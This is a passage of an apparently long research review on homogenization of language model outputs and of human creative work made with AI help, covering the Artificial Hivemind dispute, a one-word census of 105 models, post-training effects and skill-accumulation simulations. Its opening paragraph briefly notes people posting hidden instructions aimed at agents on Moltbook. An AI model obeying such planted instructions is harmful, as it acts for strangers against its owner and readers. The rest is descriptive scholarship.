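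Much of the agents' activity may reflect what people wanted. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), each agent's owner writes files that specify its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners may specify almost everything, while others leave the agent a lot of freedom. People also got around the checks meant to keep them out and posted spam and hidden instructions aimed at the agents reading the posts. A post that makes its readers repeat it could spread even if no agent or person would otherwise have chosen it.

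Many agents may post about the same idea because they copied it from each other, because their owners gave them similar instructions, or because it comes from the models' training. Copies of Claude talking to each other began discussing consciousness without any audience, so the popularity of identity and religion on Moltbook may not be a result of selection. Comment counts aren't proof of selection either, because an owner can tell an agent to comment often. Researchers could test for selection by giving agents fixed instructions, randomly varying which posts they see, and counting which ideas they repeat.

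## How similar the outputs of language models are

Selection can only act on differences, so the effect of choosing among machine-made variants depends on how much they vary. An advertiser who has a model write 100 versions of an ad gains little if they are nearly identical.

A complaint that AI writing is "all the same" can mean that one model repeats itself or that different models resemble each other, and either can happen without the other. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a cheese, eight times each. Claude Fable 5 answered gouda every time, which made the models' answers as a group more varied because the most common answer overall was cheddar. If ten models each picked at random from the same ten cheeses, each would seldom repeat itself, but switching between them would give a user no more variety than staying with one.

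Language models' outputs can be similar in wording without being similar in ideas, or the reverse. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" share most of their words but make different comparisons. "The years flow past like water" makes nearly the same comparison as "time is a river" in different words.

Whether variety is good depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) contrasts factual questions, where different answers mean errors, with brainstorming, where people want different answers. A model can offer variety by giving different replies each time or by putting several views into every reply. Dhingra reports that current models tend toward the second, so each reply can cover a range of views and still resemble the others.

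### Measuring similarity with vectors

To compare thousands of texts, researchers usually run each one through an embedding model. This program turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ²)

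The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Vectors used in practice have many more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know the scores of other pairs of texts. Two replies to the same request share a topic, a language and often a format, all of which raise their cosine similarity even if they express different ideas. To show that models are unusually alike, researchers would need to know how similar people's replies to the same request are.

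### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, and had many models answer 100 of them 50 times each. The average cosine similarity between one model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar replies. Among the 1,250 replies that 25 models gave to each request, the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average.

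Jiang and colleagues' best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the replies formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They warned that repeated exposure to such similar text could make human thought more uniform.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results. They collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of replies, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some replies offered several metaphors, so these shares add up to more than 100%. There were also many rare images, such as a glacier and a calligrapher. Jiang and colleagues shared 2,150 of their original replies, from 43 models. The river appeared in 90.2% of those,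 a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

So there was one dominant image and many rare ones, not two clusters. This correction does not make the models look more varied. The effective number of images measures variety as the number of equally common images that would be as varied as the actual mix. It would be 2 for two equal clusters, and it was 1.86 for the 617 new replies that committed to a single metaphor. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so this result overstates how repetitive models are in general.

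Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for pairs of replies to unrelated requests, which have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on the method for deciding which ideas were different. In Jiang and colleagues' study, at least 61% of all pairs of replies to the same request scored above 0.8.

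The original pairs therefore passed two to three times as often, which Schaeffer and colleagues call a residual effect. This suggests that models repeat ideas, but people do too. If half of all people compared time to a river, pairs of human replies would also pass more often than pairs chosen for having different ideas. The finding that the 50 most similar replies came from eight models also lacks a human comparison. The number of models would be one if each model's replies were entirely separate from the others', and about 22 if replies didn't depend on which model wrote them, but nobody knows what the equivalent number would be for 25 human writers.

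Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies in a small pilot, but left the replies out because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. The river is also a very old comparison, so people might choose it almost as often as models do.

### One-word answers from 105 models

The October 2026 version of Parikh's census asks models for one-word answers and counts exact matches, so it doesn't need vectors. It covers 105 models, up from 44 in an earlier version, and has 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree". "Oak" made up 95% of answers for a tree, "hammer" 95% for a tool and "rose" 92% for a flower. When asked simply to pick a word, models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

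A single answer made up at least 80% of responses in 28 of the 96 categories. The median share of the top answer was 58%, but the top virtue, "honesty", had only 23%. The one-word limit explains little of this concentration, since "oak" was just as dominant when Parikh let models reply freely. For painters, though, the limit changed the most common answer from Vincent van Gogh to Picasso.

Models that avoid the most common answer often choose the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, and Nikola Tesla made up 95% of those that named an inventor other than Thomas Edison.

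Parikh compared the models' answers for 20 categories with those from a study around 2004, in which American undergraduates listed as many examples of each category as they could. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, about 95% of the models' answers were oak, compared with 31% of the students' first answers. At these rates, three independent model answers would all be oak about 86% of the time, compared with 3% for three students' first answers. For fruit, 14% of students named orange first, but only three of 828 model answers were orange.

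The comparison is imperfect, because the students had a different task and were all from one country. In the category of countries, two-thirds of them named the United States, which models almost never did. But the gap between models and students is large and appears in 18 of the 20 categories. It also remains when each model is counted only once, by its most frequent answer. On that measure, the effective number of answers in the 14 categories with full data was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

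### Varied vocabulary, repeated openings

By one measure, AI writing is more varied than human writing. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, up to ten times each. It measured vocabulary with MTLD, which is roughly the number of words a text runs before repetition pushes its share of distinct words below a set level. All 18 models scored higher than collections of human writing in all four areas tested: emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. In emails, where text lengths were most comparable, the models scored 107 to 150 and people scored 101.5.

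MTLD measures variety within each text, so ten copies of one email could score as high as ten different emails. Roongta and colleagues also counted how often a model began its replies to the same task with the same five words. Their scores imply that the most common opening appeared in about 92% of Mistral Large's replies to a typical task, and in about 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which repeated itself least. Removing greetings and headings hardly changed the ranking.

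A model can use a rich vocabulary in each text and still begin those texts alike. The collections of human writing can't show whether people do the same, because the texts in them are not replies to the same tasks. The collections are also old, and include emails from the energy company Enron and posts from when tweets were limited to 140 characters.

### Where the similarity comes from

Models are pretrained on overlapping text, so they probably learn many of the same associations. But word frequency alone can't explain the census results. "Carrot" made up 92% of the 828 vegetable answers and "potato" only four of them, although "potato" is the more common word. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, the top answer would have averaged 12% instead of 63%.

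Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when the similarity appears. Parikh gave the census to three such series from the OLMo and Tülu families. The table shows how often each copy gave the answer that was most common among the 105 models.

| Training stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 23% | 25% | 5% |
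| After imitating good answers | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

The largest change came when developers trained the models to imitate good answers, partly because pretrained models often fail to answer the question at all. When Parikh instead compared the probabilities that a pretrained model assigned to the panel's top answers, the most common answer already ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% expected by chance.

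In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether this training creates preferences or reveals existing ones. They took a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they later tested, or used the images that became dominant. One image still came to dominate the model's output for each of four topics, including a river for time.

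They then added one metaphor for each test topic. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of later replies. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. When the added metaphor was "Time is a sandwich", the model still wrote most often about rivers and did not adopt the sandwich.

Starting the reply with "Sure! Happy to help." was enough to make the pretrained Llama model compare time to a river in 87% of its time metaphors. The pretrained OLMo and Qwen models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. So pretrained models can already produce the same metaphor most of the time, but that metaphor sometimes differs between models.

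Fortier and colleagues conclude that this stage of training can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That is too strong, because their model learned an implausible image for time after training on five to seven copies of the same example. They also tested only metaphors on five topics, and real training uses far more examples. Finding a preference after pretraining also doesn't show that it came from people, since recent pretraining data may include text written by earlier chatbots.

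Training on people's preferences could concentrate outputs further. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research arguing that raters systematically prefer familiar text. In the earlier example of training on human feedback, a higher reward raised one answer's share from 50% to 60%. A model might already give a typical answer 60% of the time and an unusual one 40%. If familiarity earned the typical answer the same extra reward, its share would rise to 69%. If raters liked both equally, its share would stay at 60%, so the training would not correct the existing imbalance.

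The reward model can cause the same problem if it gives equally popular answers different scores. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings per answer and found that reward models' scores matched the average rating less closely when answers were similar in quality. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because correlations shrink when the items differ little. The table suggests that preference training had only a small effect on the similarity of one-word answers, and slightly reduced it in Tülu.

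Developers' choices still affect how similar a model's outputs are. Two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and V3.2, descend from the same pretrained model. In the census, V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in seven. Reasoning before answering also seems to make models' answers more conventional. Of 25 models that allowed users to turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

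### Fiction before and after post-training

Li and colleagues studied what post-training does to longer writing, which one-word answers can't show. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had four successive versions of an OLMo model continue it. They compared the continuations with what the human author had written.

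One measure was how evenly a story moves between subjects. Li and colleagues turned each sentence into a vector, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. A story with distances of 2, 2, 2 and 2 scores 0, while one with distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5 scores 0.87, although both add up to 8.

The human continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged about 0.105. The pretrained model scored 8% lower, the version trained on example answers 15% lower, and the final version about 22% lower. Here, the later stages mattered about as much as the first. Post-training also reduced conflict, surprise and curiosity in favour of neutral sentences. The differences in style between the three kinds of stories were more than 90% smaller in the model continuations than in the human originals.

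*New Yorker* fiction lost the most, probably because it started furthest from the model's usual style. Surprise, curiosity or conflict appeared in 41% of its sentences, compared with 26.5% in the workshop stories and 23.2% in the StoryStar stories. The model seems to have continued all three kinds of story in much the same way.

This is better evidence than the Hivemind study's, because people and models continued the same stories. But the human authors already knew where their stories were going, and the results come from a single family of models. The pretrained version received only the story, while the later ones were also told to continue it, so the first change may partly reflect the instruction. More even movement isn't necessarily worse, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether readers enjoyed the continuations less.

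### Asking for something different

Jiang and colleagues tried to increase variety with min-p sampling, another way of choosing each token. They called for changes to training because most pairs of replies remained very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence that remedies without retraining, such as changing the prompt, would also fail.

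Each of five prompts intended to produce more original metaphors usually increased variety, as measured by vectors. One of them told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the best prompts, the most common idea's share of the replies that Claude could classify fell from 48% to about 35%.

However, the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of replies that Claude could not classify also roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so the prompts may have produced new ideas that were not counted, or just vaguer metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the metaphors were any good.

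Models can also give the same few answers when asked for something unusual. When Parikh asked the earlier panel of 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits instead of four, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. A user who asks for an unusual fruit gets something less common than an apple, but if everyone asks, most people get durian or rambutan.

Asking for several options may work better. Of the 37 images in Schaeffer and colleagues' time metaphors, 26 appeared only in replies that listed more than one. Most of those replies came from five of the 15 models, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it shows that some models can produce rarer images than the ones they list first.

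### Concentration and collapse

It isn't clear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing models from different companies that came out at about the same time. The average cosine similarity between paired models' answers rose from about 0.50 to more than 0.60 when they were asked for original uses of everyday objects, but only from about 0.66 to just under 0.68 for Jiang and colleagues' requests.

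Changes in format could explain some of the growing similarity that Patel and colleagues measured. In a pilot for the census, a vector measure ranked Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 as the most unusual model because its replies were long and heavily formatted, but its one-word answers were fairly conventional. If newer models have adopted similar lengths and layouts, Patel and colleagues' measure would show them becoming more alike even if their ideas had not changed. Parikh found no overall trend in how conventional answers were after separating small models from large ones. Answers became more conventional across successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models, but less conventional in some recent Claude models.

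There is strong evidence that models from different companies often give the same answer when a request has many valid short answers. In most of the categories tested, they did this much more than American students did. In longer writing, models reuse the same images and openings, and the fiction of at least one model family became more uniform during post-training.

Collapse would mean more than similarity. It would mean that, across open-ended writing, models' outputs have narrowed to a few ideas and are far less varied than people's. Nobody has shown this. Rare answers still appear, and how often depends on the prompt and on how developers train the model. To test for collapse directly, researchers could have people answer the same prompts under supervision, so that they couldn't use chatbots, and then compare how often people and models repeat each idea.

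## How AI use changes the variety of human work

People who use a chatbot for creative work may write up one of its ideas in their own words, or have it polish a draft they wrote. Their work could therefore stay varied even if models' unaided answers are much alike. Researchers call a loss of variety among a group's works homogenization. To test whether AI use causes it, they compare the work of people who had AI help with the work of people who didn't.

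### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One randomly chosen group worked without AI. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Of those who could ask for an idea, 88% did. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some of the writers had access to AI.

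| Compared with writers without AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a publishable book. To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser turned the stories into vectors, took the cosine between each story and the average of the others in its group, and multiplied it by 100. An increase of 0.87 points is 10.7% of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI. The stories with AI help were also about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas.

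The gains went mainly to less creative writers. Before the experiment, everyone took a short test that asks for ten words as different from each other as possible. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised usefulness by 11.5% and enjoyment by up to 22.6%, which brought their stories level with those of high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories. The ratings could hardly have reflected this loss of variety, because someone who reads six stories is unlikely to notice that a plot has become common. A reader who saw the same plot every week might rate it lower.

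*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI help were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity figure comes from only six comparisons with 1,017 participants, and two of the six are from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, so a few new experiments could change it a lot.

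### Who supplies the idea and who writes it

Collections of model output produced without human help are usually less diverse than collections of human work. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports this for all five datasets it compares, though the gap ranges from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as GPT-4's essays. If people simply passed on what models wrote, their work would be equally uniform, but newer experiments have tested the effect of people doing part of the work themselves.

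In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) compared 11 ways for a person and a model to divide the work of writing very short stories and proposing scientific hypotheses, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Copying the model's answer took the least effort and raised quality the most among the simpler arrangements, but it also reduced diversity the most. The loss was smaller when people edited the model's draft or the model edited theirs. When the model supplied ideas and people did the writing, the hypotheses were more diverse than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less diverse. When people supplied the ideas and the model did the writing, the results were less diverse for both tasks.

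Nguyen and colleagues also derived how diversity depends on the share of people who use AI. Suppose that we pick two works at random and measure how different they are. If a share x of people use AI, both works come from AI users with probability x², neither does with probability (1 − x)², and exactly one does with probability 2x(1 − x). The average difference is therefore

D(x) = (1 − x)² × D_H + x² × D_A + 2x(1 − x) × D_HA,

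where D_H is the average difference between two works made without AI, D_A between two made with it, and D_HA between one of each.

Suppose D_H is 0.6, D_A is 0.4 and D_HA is 0.7. The AI users' works are much alike but differ from everyone else's, so they add variety while AI users are a minority. Diversity rises to 0.625 when a quarter of people use AI, returns to 0.6 when half do, and falls to 0.4 when everyone does. Several of the curves Nguyen and colleagues plotted peak this way. A study of a population in which only some people use AI can therefore find no loss of variety even if universal use would cause a large one. But Nguyen and colleagues varied the adoption rate by mixing works from separate groups. In a real population, people who don't use AI would also see, and perhaps imitate, the work of those who do.

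*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that AI ideas can leave variety intact. In the study, people wrote metaphors in English and briefly explained them. When AI suggested both the metaphor and the explanation, the metaphors became more alike. Among native speakers, a metaphor's average similarity to the others rose from 0.421 without AI to 0.457. When people thought of their own metaphor and AI helped only with the explanation, the figure was 0.426, and across all writers the difference from writing without AI was not significant.

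Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A metaphor is little more than an idea, so someone who accepts a suggested one has almost nothing left to add, whereas someone who turns an idea into a story makes many further choices. Dong and Yakura's results also depended on what they compared. When they included the explanations, AI-polished entries were more alike than those written without AI. So polishing preserved the variety of ideas but made the prose more uniform.

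Dong and Yakura found that non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers' when neither group had AI-generated ideas. They detected no such difference when both groups had them. This doesn't establish that AI removed the difference, because the change in the gap between the groups was not statistically significant.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding one person to a writing process otherwise run by AI. The experiment used 333 people and produced 427 stories. Each story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or model at each step. Human raters judged stories made entirely by AI to be more creative than stories made entirely by people, but the AI stories were less diverse. A human planner increased diversity without reducing creativity. Human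 revisers also increased diversity but reduced creativity. Having a person write or review made much less difference.

The planner's influence lasted because the models mostly kept and expanded the material they received, while people more often cut or transformed it. Li, Hu and colleagues measured the planner's effect against stories made entirely by AI, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used human work as their baseline. A human idea can therefore make machine-written stories more varied, though still less varied than human ones.

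The effect of AI on variety also depends on the instructions that people give a model. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US electoral college, and another model, GPT-5, scored the essays. The essays became much more alike in how they connected their parts. The variance of that score fell by 70% to 78%, so the typical difference between essays roughly halved. But the essays came to differ more in how many perspectives they considered, and more specific instructions turned a loss of variety in the depth of argument into a gain. The experiment measures only the effect of rewriting by a model, because the students did not use the model themselves.

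Much of the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same assistant. Nguyen and colleagues found that using five models and a range of personas, instead of one model, increased diversity in most arrangements. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with story plots from ten personas and reached a similar conclusion. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), groups of people, groups of models and mixed groups produced stories over many rounds. The models' stories were the most diverse at first but became more alike. The mixed groups' stories started about as diverse as the human groups' and ended as the most diverse.

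### Word use on the web and in research papers

Experiments last minutes or hours, so they can't show whether years of AI use have changed what people write. Researchers can find this out from published text, although they can seldom tell who used AI.

Bestvater and colleagues estimated how many web pages are machine-written and also counted features that AI models tend to overuse. They included only English pages published after ChatGPT's release.

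| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| AI-typical words, such as "delve" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Over the whole period, em dashes became about twice as frequent and AI-typical words more than doubled in frequency. Most of the increase in AI-typical words happened within the first year, and they have become only about a fifth more common since then. Em dashes hardly increased before 2025. Successive models may have differed in how often they used these words and em dashes, which would explain the timing. The figures for early 2023 are the least certain, because they can include only pages that were a few months old. The word list includes some very common words, such as "key" and "significant", whose frequency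 also depends on the topic.

These increases don't show that human writers changed their habits. If people use five em dashes per 10,000 words and machines use 23, the average reaches 11 once a third of the text is machine-written, even if no human writer changes. Speech provides better evidence of a change in people. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites a study by Yakura and colleagues, which found that words typical of chatbots have become more frequent in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. In the same study, brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them.

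*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers, all that the researchers could obtain from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. The word "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. In 2024 both words were also common in papers that never mentioned language models, so authors were not just quoting chatbots. Kosch and colleagues cite earlier research in which several such words became rarer soon after people learned to associate them with AI. Authors may have begun to avoid "delve" for that reason, though newer models may also use it less.

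Vocabulary became more varied while these words spread. The median paper's score on MTLD, the measure of vocabulary variety that *SlopBench* uses, rose by 18.9%, from 91.4 at the 2021–23 conferences to 108.6 at the 2024–26 conferences.

The two trends are compatible. Even at its peak, "delve" appeared less than once in a typical paper, too rarely to affect a measure of the whole vocabulary. New words can also make a paper's vocabulary more varied, as when an author who used to write "show" ten times now writes "show" six times, "underscore" twice and "showcase" twice. If every author makes the same change, every paper becomes more varied, but the papers don't become more different from each other.

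Kosch and colleagues conclude that the prose did not homogenize, but the rise in MTLD is poor evidence for this. Models scored higher than people on MTLD in *SlopBench*, so we would expect it to rise if authors left more of the writing to AI. A better test is how many four-word phrases different papers share. In random samples of 25 papers, the percentage of phrases that appeared in at least two papers was 0.37% to 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, 0.42% to 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and 0.39% in 2026. The increase was small, began before ChatGPT existed and ended when AI use was probably at its highest, so it offers little support for the claim that AI has made the papers more alike.

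The style of the papers has nevertheless changed quickly. Given one paper from 2021–23 and one from 2024–26, a program using only function words such as "of" and "were" could pick the newer one 86% of the time. For a similar split at 2014, it was right only 58% of the time. AI is one possible cause, but CHI also grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in new authors and subjects. Some changes, such as the shift to longer words, seem to have begun in 2021 or 2022, before authors could have used ChatGPT.

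When AI use shifts writers' average style, it can also reduce the differences between them. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model each writer's eventual style as a weighted average of the writer's preferred style and the style of a shared assistant. Suppose that two writers would use a certain construction in 10% and 30% of their paragraphs, and that the assistant uses it in 50%. If both writers give the assistant a weight of three-quarters, they end up at 40% and 45%, so the construction becomes more common and the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to five. If each writer instead added 20 points, they would reach 30% and 50%, and the gap would stay the same. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that assistants personalized to each writer can preserve differences. They tested the model only on simulated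 data, so the weights real writers give their assistants are unknown.

### When AI leads people to try new things

The clearest case of AI making people more original is still Go, where players went beyond AlphaGo's moves and found new ones of their own. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so players could check whether a strange move worked. Fiction has no such test, and an unusual plot that might have become popular can easily disappear.

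Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They expect AI to help people find the best solution faster when the goal is well defined, and see more long-term risk in heavy use when progress means discovering new kinds of solution. The hypotheses in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment show that AI ideas can add variety in an open-ended task too, at least when people do the writing.

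### Why people might use AI too much

Doshi and Hauser's social dilemma assumes that the cost of similarity falls on someone other than the person who uses AI. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, consider what happens if it falls on the user. They treat a model as a source of ideas that loses value as more people draw on it. In their formula, using the model pays if

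B > γ(1 − exp(−XΔ)),

where B is the benefit of using it, γ is the value of being distinctive, X is the number of other users, and Δ is how much more two of the model's outputs overlap than two human works do. If B is 3, γ is 10 and Δ is 0.05, using the model pays when seven other people use it but not when eight do. People would therefore stop adopting it before everyone's work became similar.

Azad and Baten compared three leading models with people on short stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects. All three models' outputs overlapped more than people's did. Giving the models varied personas or a higher temperature brought the overlap closer to the human level. The comparison used text the models wrote without people, so it can overstate the overlap in what people make from that text.

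People have less reason to stop conforming if their distinctiveness mainly benefits others. In an extension of Thejaswi and colleagues' model, writers gain from sounding clear and fluent but ignore the value of their unusual style to everyone else, so they conform more than would be best for the group. Which account fits better depends on whether audiences notice and penalize similarity. Buyers who see 30 slogans side by side probably do, while readers of separate short stories may not.

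### Copying the best performer

Zhong and colleagues examine a slower harm by adding AI to a mathematical model of how skills accumulate. Much human skill is cumulative, because each generation builds on the discoveries of earlier ones and can achieve things that no one could have invented alone. Joseph Henrich proposed the original model in 2004, partly to explain how the people of Tasmania could have lost skills that their ancestors had.

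In each generation, every learner tries to copy the best performer of the previous one. Most fall short, but a few do better, through luck or a useful mistake. The best of the new generation then becomes the model for the next. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good outcomes, which suits cases where people make several attempts and keep the best. The parameter alpha (α) is the typical error, or how far below the old best the most common result lies. Beta (β) is the spread of the results. If the old best has skill z, then

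average learner = z − α + 0.58β

best of N learners = z − α + β(0.58 + ln N), on average.

Zhong and colleagues distinguish two ways of using AI. People who use it as a complement ask for suggestions but do most of the work themselves. People who use it as a substitute let it produce most of the result. In the main simulation, complement use reduces α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitute use halves both. The table applies these reductions to 1,000 learners with illustrative starting values of α = 5 and β = 1. Each row assumes everyone uses AI the same way.

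| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner compared with the old best | Best learner compared with the old best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

People who use AI as a substitute for their own work do better on average than people who use it as a complement, but the best of them do worse than the best complement users. They make fewer large errors but also have fewer large successes, and only the best result sets the starting point for the next generation.

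Learners also choose how to use AI. Each learner compares their skill with that of a random other person and tends to adopt that person's way of using AI if that person is more skilled. With the values in the table, a random substitute user is more skilled than a random complement user about 84% of the time. Substitute users can also copy any breakthrough that a complement user makes, so they benefit from exploration without doing it themselves. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations of a single mixed population, substitute use always took over.

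The population then improves more slowly. In the example, the best performer gains 1.2 per generation instead of 3.1. By the second generation, a population of complement users would be ahead of a population of substitute users on average. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, which used different starting values and began with only 10% of people using AI, this took 18 generations.

### Separate groups

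Separate groups can prevent substitute use from taking over. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated learners into three groups, one without AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. Learners copied skills only within their group and compared AI habits within it 85% of the time. In the simulation they present, complement use spread to all three groups, whereas without boundaries substitute use took over again. The boundaries gave the group with complement users time to become more skilled. Learners in the other groups then met its more skilled members and copied how they used AI.

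This result is sensitive to the model's settings. In 100 runs with other settings, complement use spread reliably only when more than 90% of comparisons stayed within the group. The settings printed for the 85% simulation also give both kinds of use the same α. That would leave substitute users with no advantage over complement users, so one of the values is probably a misprint.

Using no AI might be better than complement use, even where complement use does better than substitute use. In the 100 runs, complement use cut α by 20% and β by 50%, while substitute use cut α by 30% and β by 75%. If the starting values were the same as in the earlier simulations (α = 1 and β = 0.5), a group of 333 people would gain about 2.2 per generation without AI, 0.8 with complement use and 0.1 with substitute use.

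Boundaries also have a drawback, since a smaller group has fewer chances of an exceptional success. With the values in the table, the best of 333 complement users gains about 2.1 per generation, compared with 3.1 for the best of 1,000. The smaller group's gain is still more than the 1.2 for a single large population of substitute users. Zhong and colleagues recommend both preserving boundaries between organisations and training specialised models on different data.

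### How far the assumptions can be trusted

The outcome depends on reductions in error and spread that Zhong and colleagues assumed rather than measured. By their formula, complement use leads to faster progress than substitute use if

(extra cut in spread)/(extra cut in error) > α/(β(0.58 + ln N)),

where "extra" means how much more substitute use cuts than complement use does. In the example, the left side is 0.45/0.3 = 1.5 and the right side is 0.67. If substitute use reduced the spread by only a quarter instead of half, the two would be about equal, and substitute use would be better for individuals at no cost to the group.

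The effect also depends on group size. With 15 or fewer learners, the best substitute user would do slightly better than the best complement user, though both would fall short of the old best and the group would lose skill. Larger populations therefore have more to lose from substitute use. The paper's main text makes the same point, but its supplement states that larger populations can better withstand the loss of spread, which is the opposite of what the formula implies.

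The experiments on stories and metaphors can't supply the missing numbers, because they measure how different works are, while β measures how much skill varies. A hundred writers could produce very different stories that are all equally good, or nearly identical ones that vary widely in quality. Doshi and Hauser's comparison of more and less creative writers comes closer to measuring variation in skill. AI ideas narrowed the quality gap between the two groups, as assumed in the model, but they did so by improving the weaker writers' stories without making the stronger writers' stories worse. If AI use in general only removes poor results, it won't slow progress, because the next generation copies the best. But eight-sentence stories leave little room for exceptional work, so the experiment could have missed an effect on the very best results.

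Speed could also change the result, because the model measures time in generations, not years. If substitute users finished two and a half rounds of learning in the time complement users needed for one, both populations would improve equally fast.

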